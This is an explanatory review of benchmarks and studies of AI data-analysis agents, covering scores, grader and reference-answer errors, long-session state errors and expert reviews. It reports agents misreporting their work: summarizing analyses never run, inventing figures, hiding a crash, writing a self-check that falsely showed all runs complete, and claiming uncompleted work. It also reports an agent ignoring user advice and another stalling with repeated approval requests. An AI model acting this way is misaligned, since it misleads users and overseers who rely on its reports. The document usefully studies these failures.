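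Rerunning a question is thus useful to an analyst mainly as a warning. If an agent is right in four runs out of five, the wrong answer will differ from the other four. But most failures are on questions where none of the five runs produced a correct answer. Five runs are too few to show that those questions are impossible for the agent, because an agent with a 10% chance of answering correctly would still fail all five 59% of the time.

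Teams had submitted 29 entries to the public leaderboard by the time of the paper. In March 2026, the leaderboard's page, EPIC Data Lab's *Data Agent Benchmark*, described an earlier version of the benchmark with 54 questions. Scores on that version aren't comparable with the 57%.

Two other benchmarks from the summer of 2026 have top scores in the same range. In *DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026), agents operated a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 56.7% of 275 tasks, and no open model reached 1%. *AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) covers 344 tasks and gives partial credit. The best combination of model and harness scored 48.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 46.7% in one harness and 31.6% in another, where it often stopped before it had a solution. Steps such as validating data, summarizing it and calculating statistics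 caused the largest share of failures. Sun and colleagues reran some of the tasks that had exceeded their limits, allowing more time or more steps, but scores did not improve significantly.

### How errors change as models improve

*Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors of weak and strong models on the same questions. Its benchmark, SDABench, came out in July 2026 and has 6,000 questions about synthetic scientific datasets and 527 about real ones. Each of the 15 models gave its reasoning and answer in a single reply, so the results are better evidence of how models choose an analysis than of how agents carry one out.

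GPT-5.4 had the highest score on the synthetic questions, 58% when it had to answer without a list of options. Its score depended heavily on the type of question:

| Type of question | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Describe the data | 95% |
| Test a claim statistically | 67% |
| Look for patterns | 54% |
| Estimate the effect of a cause | 53% |
| Explain the mechanism | 47% |
| Predict new values | 35% |

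Shi and colleagues sorted each wrong answer by the model's first mistake. It might have misunderstood the question, picked the wrong variables, used the wrong method, misjudged how the variables are related, or drawn a conclusion that its analysis did not support. The two Llama models, the weakest in the test, picked the wrong variables often in more than 30% of cases, a mistake stronger models seldom made. GPT-5.4 most often chose the wrong method or misused one, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more often misjudged how variables are related.

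In the sales example, a weak model might average the order numbers instead of the amounts. A stronger model would use the right columns but might attribute the whole 20-dollar gap between South and North to the region, even though excluding wholesale customers reduces the gap by 5 dollars. The second error is harder to catch because the code looks right, and a reviewer has to know something about the business to notice it.

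Part of this shift would occur even if models' skill at choosing methods stayed the same. Suppose a weak model picks the wrong variables in 30 of 100 questions and then uses the wrong method in a fifth of the remaining 70, making 14 method errors. A stronger model picks the wrong variables in only 5 questions and uses the wrong method in a fifth of the remaining 95, so it makes 19 method errors despite choosing methods equally well. Shi and colleagues likewise attribute the shift to better choices early in the analysis, not to a decline in reasoning.

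Specialist knowledge also becomes more important. Nie and colleagues wrote 90 questions about published biology datasets, and the best model answered only 43% of them. They examined 50 failures from each of four models and found that between 85% and 96% came from misunderstanding the biology or misusing its specialized software. Failures on general questions, by contrast, mostly came from weak statistics or planning.

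As with DABstep, training on similar questions raises scores a great deal. After Shi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on other questions from the same templates, its score rose from 5% to 53%, close to that of the leading models. A company comparing models can't tell from a benchmark score alone how much of it comes from such training.

### Wrong reference answers

All these scores are valid only if the reference answers are right. Ma and colleagues cite an audit of two well-known benchmarks for writing database queries, which found errors in 52.8% of the questions in one and 62.8% in the other. On such questions, an agent may lose the point for a correct answer or gain it by making the same mistake as the answer key.

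The reference answers in InfiAgent-DABench came from OpenAI's data-analysis tool. Hu and colleagues put each question to the tool three times and kept the question only if all three answers agreed. Experts then judged 93% of those answers correct and removed the others. Requiring agreement filters out random errors but not errors the tool makes every time, so the experts had to catch those.

Nie and colleagues still found missing answers, answers that belonged to other questions, and rounding instructions that contradicted the answer key. GPT-4o scores about 76% on the original questions, according to *Data Interpreter*, and 92% on the cleaned ones. The two tests used different harnesses, so cleaning may not explain the whole difference. But errors in the benchmark probably caused a good part of what looked like GPT-4o's mistakes in 2024.

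### Right answers without the data

Nie and colleagues also gave models the questions without the data files. Scores fell by an average of only 40.5% on QRData, a benchmark of statistical questions, so the models kept more than half of their usual score. Scores fell by 44.4% on another benchmark and by 86.8% on InfiAgent-DABench.

A model can get such a question right without analyzing the data. It can guess if the question is multiple-choice, or use common sense if, for example, the question asks whether smoking is associated with lung disease. The question and its answer may also have been in the model's training data, which researchers call contamination. If the model presents a correct answer obtained in any of these ways as the result of an analysis, that result is fabricated, but an ordinary benchmark still gives it full marks.

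Nie and colleagues filtered out such questions by giving them to five leading models without the data and dropping each one that at least three models answered correctly. On QRData, this lowered the models' scores by up to about a fifth. Egg and colleagues guard against contamination by keeping most of DABstep's reference answers secret. Ma and colleagues cut the agents off from the internet so that they couldn't download the original, undamaged data.

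### Graders that are too strict or too lenient

Automatic grading adds its own errors. Hu and colleagues first had GPT-4 grade free-form answers, but it agreed with human experts only 67% of the time. They switched to questions with a single short answer that a program can check. Shi and colleagues also start with fixed rules and use GPT-4o only when the rules find no match.

The Data Agent Benchmark uses a separate checking program for each question, which looks for the correct answer anywhere in the reply and ignores the rest. One question asks for all English-language books in a certain category with a perfect average rating. An agent that listed every book in the category would pass, because the list would include the correct titles. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this leniency and explain that checking for extra wrong information would require a human or a language model. The 57% may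 therefore include some answers that an analyst would reject.

A question with a single correct answer must also leave the agent few choices. Ma and colleagues exclude questions such as "why are my sales going down?", and the question about the passenger list does not allow the agent to clean the data further. A benchmark version of the manager's first message would have to define a refund, so the agent would no longer have to notice that the definition was missing.

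## Benchmarks of long sessions that build on earlier results

In a long analysis, most of the definitions an agent needs come from earlier messages. By the twentieth request, it may be working with three filters, two versions of a score and a table it built an hour ago. The analytical state is the set of filters, definitions, assumptions and intermediate results in effect at a given point.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LongDS-Bench*, built long sessions in which requests keep using and changing that state. Once a state exists, a request can use it in five ways:

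| Operation | Effect | Example from the sales data |
|---|---|---|
| Inherit | Uses the current state as it is | "Now show the same averages by month." |
| Update | Changes the state from now on | "From here on, count exchanges as refunds." |
| Temporarily change | Changes it for one reply only | "What if we left out orders under 5 dollars?" |
| Roll back | Answers from an earlier state | "What was the gap under our first definition of a refund?" |
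| Combine | Mixes several of these operations | "Use the first definition, but with the new regions." |

Users seldom say which operation they want. When the manager asks for the averages without wholesale customers, the request could be an update or a temporary change. If the manager then asks for a breakdown by month, the agent has to guess whether to include wholesale customers.

In one LongDS session, the agent looks for promising markets in Netflix data over 36 turns. In turn 1 it builds tables from the raw files, and in turn 2 it makes a first list of candidate markets. In turn 3 it uses those candidates and their scoring weights to find out what contributes most to the scores. In turn 18 the cutoff for a long film changes, but only for that reply.

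In turn 24, the agent must work out how much a penalty for director concentration has affected the top markets. To do this, it has to combine the list of markets from turn 23 with the pre-penalty scores from turn 12. If it overwrote those scores when it applied the penalty, it must calculate them again.

### Thirty-three requests in a row

Xu and colleagues based LongDS on public notebooks (documents that combine code, results and text) from Kaggle, a website for data analysts. The benchmark has 2,225 turns across 68 sessions, or about 33 per session. An average session includes 8.4 updates, 6.6 temporary changes and 5.8 rollbacks. On average, a request builds directly on 2.9 earlier turns, and the earliest of these is 11.3 turns back.

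The agent works in a Python session that stays open throughout, and it can take up to 40 steps per turn. Its context includes the earlier requests, replies and code. Every turn has its own reference answer, calculated from the correct state, so a mistake in turn 5 can still lower the agent's score in turn 30.

| Model | Average accuracy | Steps per session |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.45% | 118 |
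| GPT-5.4 | 43.50% | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.56% | 170 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.72% | 115 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.97% | 133 |

The order of the top models is uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals for Gemini (41.8% to 55.0%) and GPT-5.4 (36.1% to 50.9%) overlap. Memorized answers are not a serious concern here, because GPT-5.4 scored only 1.7% without the data files.

Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first tenth of a session and the last. It also depended on what the request did with the state:

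| Type of request | All five models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Create something new | 44.4% | 52.4% |
| Update | 32.2% | 41.1% |
| Temporary change | 28.5% | 36.7% |
| Rollback | 22.2% | 33.0% |

The two results overlap because a rollback needs an earlier state to return to, so it can't come at the start of a session. Late requests also depend on more earlier results, and the analysis may get harder, since many notebooks begin with simple counts and end with statistical models. The 47-point fall combines these effects. An experiment that gave the agent a correct set of tables just before turn 30 would show how much of the fall comes from earlier mistakes.

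### One mistake, many wrong answers

For a closer look at the failures, Xu and colleagues had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, classify 3,207 wrong answers from 33 of the sessions. Some were ordinary errors such as faulty code or a misunderstood statistic. Three other types arise only in long sessions, and the sales data can illustrate each of them:

- In a memory error, the agent forgets a rule from earlier in the session. For example, the manager's first message excludes refunds, and by turn 20 the agent is counting them again.
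- In a state-management error, the agent picks the wrong version of something. It has one table with wholesale customers and one without, and it uses the wrong one.
- In a cascade error, the agent handles the current request correctly but starts from a result that was already wrong.

Suppose the join in the first message counts some Southern orders twice, which gives the South an average of 75.00 dollars instead of 80.00. When the manager later asks for the gap between South and North, the agent correctly subtracts 60.00 from 75.00 and reports 15.00. An agent that left the wholesale filter on would also report 15.00 (70.00 − 55.00). The correct answer is 20.00, and only the code shows which mistake the agent made.

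Together, the three types made up 52% (GPT-5.4) to 69% (Kimi K2.6) of a model's failures. Cascade errors were the most common, followed by state-management errors. Codex counts every answer spoiled by an earlier mistake, and a single bad join can spoil twenty, so cascade errors can outnumber other types even if they come from only a few original mistakes. Preventing one early mistake can therefore save many answers. The (1 − p)ⁿ formula for long chains of steps would be too pessimistic here because it assumes that one mistake ruins everything after it, while a request in LongDS depends directly on only about three earlier turns.

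Simple forgetting was the least common of the three, partly because the earlier messages were still in the agent's context, so it could look up any rule. It is harder to work out which of several rules, tables or scores now applies. In the experiments by Tack and colleagues, GPT-5.1 similarly had more trouble identifying the user's current task after a switch than keeping track of new or revised conditions.

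The classification rules also favor this result, because they required Codex to choose state management over memory whenever the problem involved a specific table, score or set of candidates. People who classified 200 of the errors without seeing Codex's labels agreed with it on 81.5% of them. That is good enough to support the broad pattern, but the exact shares are uncertain.

### Fewer steps as the session goes on

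Agents took an average of 4.3 fewer steps per turn late in a session than early on. Some of the decline is efficient, because agents don't need to load and clean the same files again. Xu and colleagues suspect that agents also check less, which would let early mistakes persist. The step counts alone can't show how much of the decline comes from skipped checks.

Models that took more steps were not reliably more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took about two and a half times as many steps as GPT-5.4 and scored slightly lower. The comparison covers only five models, which differ in many other ways, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if the same model did more checking. The limit of 40 steps per turn was probably not the main problem, since even Claude averaged only about five.

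Another experiment tested whether the Python session itself was lowering the agent's accuracy. Xu and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 and wiped the session once, at turn 2, 4, 6 or 15. The reset deleted every table and variable but left the conversation in the agent's context, so the agent had to rebuild what it needed. They compared its accuracy on the remaining turns with its accuracy on the same turns in the original run.

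The reset helped slightly when GPT-5.4 had answered up to 70% of the remaining turns correctly in the original run, but did substantial harm when it had answered more than 70% correctly. Xu and colleagues conclude that a reset can remove faulty tables but also destroys good ones.

That explanation is plausible, but chance would produce a similar pattern. Suppose GPT-5.4 would average 50% on a session over many runs but scored 20% in the original one. A second run would probably score higher even without a reset. Likewise, if the original run had scored 95%, a second would probably score lower. A second set of runs without a reset would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

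Even if the effect is real, it is hard to use, because an analyst would have to know that a session had gone wrong before resetting it, and cascade errors occur without warning.

### How far to trust the LongDS scores

The researchers used Codex in almost every stage of building LongDS. They wrote three sessions themselves, and Codex drafted the rest from these examples. Experts with graduate-level training reviewed the drafts. Codex then solved the tasks, and the researchers investigated any answer that differed from the reference. Finally, they removed some reminders of earlier filters and definitions from the requests and checked that each answer could still be derived. Removing the reminders makes the sessions more realistic, but any ambiguity the researchers missed would count against the agents.

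Codex also got the best score when Xu and colleagues tested it on 12 of the sessions, with 65.55% against Gemini's 61.17%. These sessions were easier than average, as Gemini's score shows. GPT-5.4, the model inside Codex, scored 56.98% in the simpler harness used for the main test, which is a more useful comparison. A better harness and a higher reasoning setting may therefore add several points, although Codex may have had an advantage on tasks it helped to write.

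DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was also one of the models tested, graded the answers. It had to mark an answer wrong if any requested value was missing or incorrect, so a ranking of five markets with one wrong score received no credit. In a check of 450 grades, human reviewers agreed with 93%. DeepSeek accepted 22 answers that the reviewers rejected, and rejected 9 that they accepted. If the same error rates applied to Gemini's answers, its true score would be about 46% instead of 48%.

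Newer models have since replaced all five. *StateGuard* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 47.14% for GPT-5.5 on LongDS, and 54.12% when a separate model records and checks the analytical state. Differences of a few points between separate experiments mean little, but GPT-5.5 clearly had not solved the problem. Liao and colleagues also measured the rate of extra errors in later results when an earlier result was wrong. With the separate model, this rate fell only from 55.3% to 51.3%, so most of the link between early and late errors remained.

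### Agents that rush and agents that keep asking

LongDS uses a fixed list of requests, so the user never reacts to what the agent does. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) built *IDA-Bench* with a simulated user who responds to the agent's work. They turned 25 recent Kaggle notebooks into guided analyses that each end with a file of predictions. In one, the agent has to predict which passengers of a fictional spaceship ended up in another dimension.

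Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays the user. It has access to about eight of the notebook author's decisions or discoveries, such as that a missing spending amount means zero. It gives detailed advice only when the agent asks for guidance or does something that contradicts them. A run succeeds if the agent's predictions are at least as accurate as the original notebook's.

| Model | Successful runs | Valid prediction file | Turns | Pieces of code |
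|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 88% | 18.2 | 11.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | 100% | 5.3 | 9.0 |
| o4-mini | 40% | 96% | 9.2 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 96% | 9.1 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12% | 68% | 7.2 | 12.2 |
| o3 | 4% | 12% | 9.7 | 1.1 |

Claude and Gemini succeeded equally often, but Claude tended to press ahead, while Gemini kept restating its plan and asking for approval, sometimes until it reached the limit of 30 rounds. In one session, the user recommended compressing the word and character features separately before combining them, but Claude ignored this and submitted predictions from its earlier model.

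Li and colleagues describe these as different personalities, one overconfident and the other overcautious. However, their instructions told every agent to get the user's explicit approval before any important change to the data. Gemini was partly following these instructions, and a harness with different ones might have fixed the problem. Claude's behavior is harder to attribute to the instructions, because they also told it to follow the user's requests.

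An agent that rushes and finishes in five turns also receives less information from a user who holds it back until it becomes relevant. DeepSeek-R1 once submitted a simple median as its prediction in the first round and then kept using medians for the rest of the session. Models in the split-instruction experiments similarly kept their premature answers.

When the simulated user gave DeepSeek-V3 precise instructions a few at a time, its success rate rose from 24% to only about 40%. The conversations also became much longer, and fewer of them ended with a valid file.

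The success rates somewhat understate how well the agents did. If agents are allowed to fall short of the notebook's result by up to 5% of the gap between that result and a perfect score, Gemini's success rate rises from 40% to 64% and o4-mini's from 40% to 68%. The simulated user also made mistakes. A second model compared its messages with the notebook and found cases where it proposed other algorithms or dropped columns that the analysis needed. An agent that followed such advice could fail because of it.

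With 25 tasks, each success adds four percentage points to the score, and luck had a large effect on the results. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded on about 25% of tasks in a single attempt, but succeeded in all three attempts on only 5%.

### Summaries of work that never happened

In IDA-Bench the user sees only the agent's summary, not the code. Several agents wrote summaries that didn't match what they had done. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that it had optimized a model's settings when it had simply picked them. DeepSeek-R1 and o3 sometimes summarized an analysis without running any code, and even made up numerical results.

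o3 was an extreme case. It exchanged almost ten messages with the user per session but ran only about one piece of code, and 88% of its sessions ended without a valid file. Transluce's findings about o3 suggest that this harness was not the only cause. All these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so their results are weak evidence about current models.

A made-up result does more damage in a session than in a single reply. If the agent reports that a variable has no effect without having tested it, the user may tell it to drop the variable, and the rest of the analysis then depends on the made-up result. The simulated user had no log to check the agent's summary against.

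Agents also misjudged what their code had done when it failed halfway. When a block of code fails in a Python session, only the lines before the error have taken effect. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes carried on as if the whole block had run, and its later code failed because it referred to tables that didn't exist. If an older table with the same name is still in the session, the code will use that table without raising an error.

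### Asking what the user meant

Sometimes the missing definition isn't in the earlier conversation, as with the manager's refunds, and the agent can settle it only by asking. *Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis* (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ConDABench, a set of 1,420 questions drawn from 338 published analyses. Many of the questions leave out a choice that the original author made.

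One example question is how the ratings of low-budget horror films relate to their budgets. The published answer is a correlation of −0.1259, which is close to no relationship. The question doesn't define "low-budget", so a language model wrote analysis code and revised it until the output matched the published answer. The resulting program treats films that cost less than a million dollars as low-budget. GPT-4o plays a user who can consult this program but gives the threshold only if the agent asks. The conversation ends as soon as the agent gives a final answer, even if it is wrong.

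How often a model asked depended heavily on its harness. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

| Harness | Asked for clarification | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Assistants API | 56.6% | 69.0% |
| A simple code tool | 8.1% | 71.4% |
| InfiAgent, adapted for conversation | 4.2% | 67.1% |

GPT-4.1 asked questions roughly seven times as often in the first harness as in the second, but it was no more accurate. The first column also counts questions about the agent's own plan, such as whether to go ahead, which may not have revealed any missing definition. o3, the best model overall, answered 81% of the questions correctly with a simple code tool and asked for clarification in only 3% of conversations.

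These results could mean that o3 usually guessed the author's choice, or that many of the questions were less ambiguous than they looked. Errors in the benchmark make it hard to tell which. The automatic grader agreed with human experts on 88% of answers, and experts found that about 7% of a sample of questions needed correcting. In one case, an article named Afghanistan as the country with the highest death rate from indoor air pollution in 1990. The Solomon Islands had a higher rate, so the program that was supposed to explain the answer deleted that country from the data.

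Longer conversations more often ended in wrong answers. With the simple code tool, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 1.7 turns when it was right and 10 when it was wrong. The wrong attempts often ran long because the model kept asking for clarification or saying that the data was incomplete. Hard questions probably cause both long conversations and wrong answers, so this doesn't show that asking for clarification makes answers worse.

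o3's accuracy fell to 54% on the 103 questions for which the program took at least three attempts to reproduce the published answer, usually a sign that the author had made several unstated choices. The model still hardly ever asked for help on these questions, averaging 1.13 turns per conversation, compared with 1.07 on the others.

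## Repeated runs and expert review of complete analyses

Benchmarks mostly grade an agent's answers rather than how it reached them. Some researchers have instead had an agent repeat the same analysis many times, or asked specialists to read its plan, code and report. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), from University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital, did both, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a medical dataset that human experts had already analyzed.

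### One eye dataset, 27 runs

The data cover 7,802 eyes with a form of macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision, and 118,255 clinic visits between 2008 and 2020. The original analysis measured how long treated eyes took to reach good vision (at least 70 letters on a standard chart), how long they kept it, and how long they took to decline to 35 letters or fewer. The original code was public, so the researchers could compare the agent's work with it step by step.

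The researchers told the agent either to propose two research questions, to write and carry out a plan for the three outcomes, or to carry out a plan they supplied. They tested each of these three instructions in three modes: Chat, Code (which runs programs on the user's computer) and Cowork (the most autonomous). They ran each combination of instruction and mode three times, for a total of 27 runs.

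The agent did well at the early stages. Two graders gave its 18 research questions an average of 4.2 out of 5 for importance, but only 3.0 for novelty. It chose the right statistical framework in all nine of its plans. Of the 18 runs that included an analysis, 17 finished, and they estimated almost identical median times. For example, the estimated median time to reach good vision was either 2.03 or 2.04 years.

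### The same 184 eyes missing

The analysis of the first outcome should have included 5,978 eyes. When the agent worked from its own plan, seven of the nine runs included only 5,794, including all six in Chat and Code. Their programs used a strict inequality (such as "more than" instead of "at least"), which dropped the eyes exactly on the boundary. Taking the most common answer from the nine runs would therefore have given the wrong count. Losing 3% of the eyes hardly changed the median times, so the error could not be detected from them.

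With the researchers' plan, which specified who to include, the agent analyzed the correct number of eyes in seven of the eight completed runs. But it made a new error, repeatedly including the number of injections in the regression across runs, even though the researchers had instructed it in the plan to leave that variable out and explained why.

The regression estimates how vision at the start affects the chance of reaching good vision. In the original analysis, five extra letters raised that chance at any given moment by about 43% (a hazard ratio of 1.434). Four of the eight runs came very close to this. The other four gave ratios between 1.22 and 1.26, which suggest an effect little more than half as large.

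Good plans did not reliably lead to good code:

| The agent's plan | What its code did |
|---|---|
| Most precise about the method | Treated vision as a set of categories, against the plan, and crashed |
| Most detailed | Included the injection count that the plan excluded, giving a ratio of 1.329 |
| Least specific | Selected the right eyes and gave a ratio of 1.427 |

The nine plans show that a reviewer who approves a plan still has to read the regression formula, but they are too few to show that better plans make the code worse.

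Some departures from the original were harmless. Five runs reported the ratio per extra letter (1.075) instead of per five extra letters. Since 1.075⁵ is about 1.44, this is the same result in an unusual unit.

### Reports that matched their logs

The study's most favorable finding is that the agent rarely misreported its results. The researchers compared each results text with the log line by line, and the numbers matched in nearly all runs. The agent did much better in this respect than the agents in IDA-Bench that summarized analyses they had never run.

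A separate memory test strengthens the finding. When asked about the original paper without any files, the model gave the published figure of 5,978 eyes, though it may have used a web search. Its analyses still reported 5,794, the number their code had produced. The agent evidently reported what it had computed, even when a more plausible number was available. In one exception, its script crashed and the report gave results from a corrected rerun without mentioning the crash.

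However, a run can report its results accurately and still be wrong because the computation was faulty. One run used Python instead of R and split the patients' histories into 83,088 rows, compared with 35,949 in the original analysis. This raised the statistical model's concordance, a measure of how often it ranks two cases in the right order, from 0.749 to 0.867, so the faulty analysis looked better than the published one. The same run reversed one of the effects, and the language model wrote confidently that eyes with better vision at the start "paradoxically" kept good vision for less time.

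A clinician judged 8 of the 17 narrative summaries fully satisfactory. Seven had minor issues, and two contained clinically meaningful errors: the reversed effect and a claim that one drug was better at restoring good vision, although the original paper had found no difference. Some of the minor issues were only differences from the original paper, such as an effect of ethnicity that the paper had not reported.

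The original analysis also had flaws. It violated one of its statistical assumptions and did not account for two eyes belonging to the same patient. The agent never tested that assumption unprompted, but it ran diagnostic checks in 17 of 18 cases when the researchers asked for them. These results come from one model and one dataset that people had already cleaned, so error rates may be quite different with other models or data.

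### Five runs of the same task

Three repetitions can show that a model repeats the same mistake, but they are too few to measure how much its results vary. In *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (2026), Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues ran 15 combinations of model and reasoning setting 20 times each, five times under each of four conditions. The study comes from deepsense.ai, a company that sells AI services.

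The agents analyzed records from a simulated supply chain in which some producers deliver poor goods. No column marks the bad batches, so an agent must trace lost sales back to particular suppliers and products. Its answer is a list of supplier-product pairs, which earns

score = (pairs on both the agent's list and the true list) / (pairs on either list)

If four pairs are faulty and the agent names five pairs, three of which are faulty, it scores 3/6 = 0.5. The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean, so a higher CV means less consistent results.

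| Model and reasoning setting | Mean score | CV |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.2, extra high | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4, low | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 0.10 | 2.00 |

More reasoning made GPT-5.4 far more accurate and consistent, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse with it. Gemini's coefficient of variation was 2.00, the highest possible for five runs, which means that only one of the five scored above zero. A clearer prompt barely changed the average score across all models (0.39, compared with 0.41), while a weaker signal in the data lowered it to 0.23.

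Several runs earned perfect scores, so the data contained the answer and the low scores are failures rather than differences of opinion. Some of these failures may be technical, because an agent that twice stalled or produced no valid output received a zero. Five runs per condition also give only a rough estimate of the spread.

Łabędzki and colleagues combine the two measures into one, "Business utility":

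utility = mean · e^(−2.25 · CV^0.88)

The penalty is severe enough that an agent with a mean of 0.50 and a CV of 0.5 gets a utility of about 0.15. The constants come from research on how people feel about losing money, which is weak evidence of what an inconsistent analysis costs a business. A seller of AI services may also benefit if customers think reliability is hard to achieve. However, the means and CVs don't depend on the formula, and they support the main conclusion that most of these agents were too inconsistent to work alone.

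Results also vary when a model writes all its code before seeing any output. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six models this way and found differences between runs even with identical settings. It recommends repeating every analysis many times, using models from at least two companies.

### When two answers can both be right

Some differences between runs are legitimate, because analysts can reasonably disagree about method, but others are not. Lee, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *VIDEE*, saw both kinds when they gave 2,000 news articles to Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They asked it three times to measure sentiment toward each major person or organization, and three times to analyze media bias. For the same request, the agent built three fundamentally different pipelines with different tools and metrics.

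The task "Analyze media bias" has no single correct method, so two runs can use different pipelines without either being wrong. But the agent presented its choice as definitive and mentioned no alternatives, so a reader of one report would not know that another run might have used a different method.

Other problems in these sessions would be errors under any method. One program joined the articles into one text and cut it off after a million characters, which left only 500 to 700 articles. In three of the six sessions, the agent never ran its code but reported findings anyway, including an invented count of 156 mentions of Anthony Fauci. Lee and colleagues were developing a tool for supervising such agents, so they had some incentive to find failures. The model they used dates from early 2025.

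Human analysts' results differ too. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) cites seven studies in which independent teams tested the same hypothesis on the same data, and notes that such teams regularly reach conflicting conclusions. According to *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, many of the differences come from how the teams prepare and clean the data. In the sales example, two teams could define a refund in different ways.

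*Many AI Analysts* repeats the exercise with AI agents. Each agent receives a dataset, a hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, then makes its own choices and writes a report. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that the estimates and conclusions varied about as much as those of human teams, and that an AI reviewer considered 86% of the reports methodologically sound. Even among sound analyses, the results changed with the model and the persona assigned in the prompt.

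An agent whose repeated runs differ is therefore not necessarily worse than a group of human experts. A difference is legitimate if a competent analyst could defend both choices and the reports state them. Stating every choice is hard because many are so small that nobody thinks to list them. The researchers recovered 1,120 decisions from the agents' analyses. About a third did not fit the researchers' checklist, and at least one of these changed a conclusion.

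A manager who can get twenty defensible analyses in an afternoon may be tempted to report only the most flattering one. Reporting all twenty shows readers how much the conclusion depends on the choices made in each analysis.

### Recommendations that change on a second reading

To measure the harm from one step of a pipeline, researchers need a baseline for ordinary variation between runs. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides one. The study used 300 extracts from quarterly filings and 297 earnings-call transcripts from companies in the S&P 100 index. One model summarized each document, and another read either the summary or the original and judged the company's prospects as bearish, neutral or bullish.

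Two small models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, made the judgments. The researchers combined three readings of each text, then compared the most likely verdicts:

| What the judging model read the second time | Filings | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The original again | 7.0% changed | 5.7% changed |
| A plain summary | 31.5% changed | 24.9% changed |
| A summary that had to keep caveats and comparisons | 21.2% changed | 22.1% changed |

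These are averages of the two judging models. In *Flippin' heck*, the investment strategist Klement (2026) reports a baseline for Gemini alone of about 11% for filings and 9% for earnings calls, so Claude's must be only around 2% or 3%. Klement attributes the changes on rereading to hallucination, but a borderline company's rating can move from neutral to bullish without any hallucination.

After subtracting the baseline, the effect of a plain summary is about 25 percentage points for filings and 19 for earnings calls. Many of the summaries kept the headline results but dropped the qualifications. Facts that put a result in context made up 25% of the original filings but only 9% of their summaries. When the researchers added the missing context to summaries that had changed the verdict, the original verdict returned in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number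 of other facts.

The study measures consistency rather than accuracy because there is no correct verdict here. Consistency still matters when a harness condenses the earlier part of a long analysis. A summary that records "South 20 dollars higher" but omits "wholesale customers included" contains no false statement, but the omission could lead the agent to a different recommendation.

### Scores that are too good

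Faulty analyses can score better than correct ones. Suppose the retailer wants to predict which new orders customers will return. The old data have a column for the return shipping fee, which is filled in only when a customer sends something back. A model that uses this column will be almost perfect on past orders but useless on new ones, because nobody has paid the fee yet. This error, called data leakage, occurs when a model is trained on information it won't have when making real predictions.

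Human researchers often make the mistake of data leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan found 329 papers in 17 fields whose results did not hold up once leakage was corrected, according to *Data Leakage*, a page in DataEval's software documentation. Agents add a risk because they can try many models and keep the one with the highest score. If each attempt has a 5% chance of leakage, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts leaks is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A leaking attempt will probably score highest, and the agent will then choose it.

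*LeakBench* (2026) tested this with models that predict hospital patients' risks, using artificial data and records of real admissions. Automated systems that optimized a score reproducibly favored models with leakage, and language-model agents often did too. The benchmark's check traces where each piece of information came from and rejects models without a record of these sources. A model can avoid leakage and still predict well. One leak-free model scored 0.269 on a standard measure of prediction quality, slightly above the 0.261 of a model an expert built by hand.

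Repeating such an analysis does not help, because every run can use the same column that should have been excluded. Someone has to check when each column's values become known.

### 135 research papers by agents

The largest review of complete analyses is *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions. Scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions that a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents received the original paper, its code and data, and all the conditions. They had no time limit and could revise their work up to five times.

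None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check, which covers honest and accurate reporting. The most common defects were mismatches between paper and code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the records (85) and claims of work the agent had not completed (68). In 23 papers, the agent had used data during development that it was supposed to reserve for the final test, which is another form of leakage. Only two papers contained results that the agent had typed into the code and presented as computed.

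A paper failed if it missed even one of about 18 criteria. Allowing it to miss up to 10% of them would still have failed 104 papers, so the strict pass mark explains only a small part of the result.

Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs and found weak self-checking in 58. In one case, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule. It then wrote a program to check for missing results based on the same schedule, so the program missed the four experiments and reported 41 of 41 runs complete.

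Longer runs did not produce better papers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked for a median of 19.5 hours and never passed the integrity check, while GPT-6 Astra took 1.3 hours and passed in 11 of 15 runs. Among runs by the same agent, longer ones were no better or worse than shorter ones.

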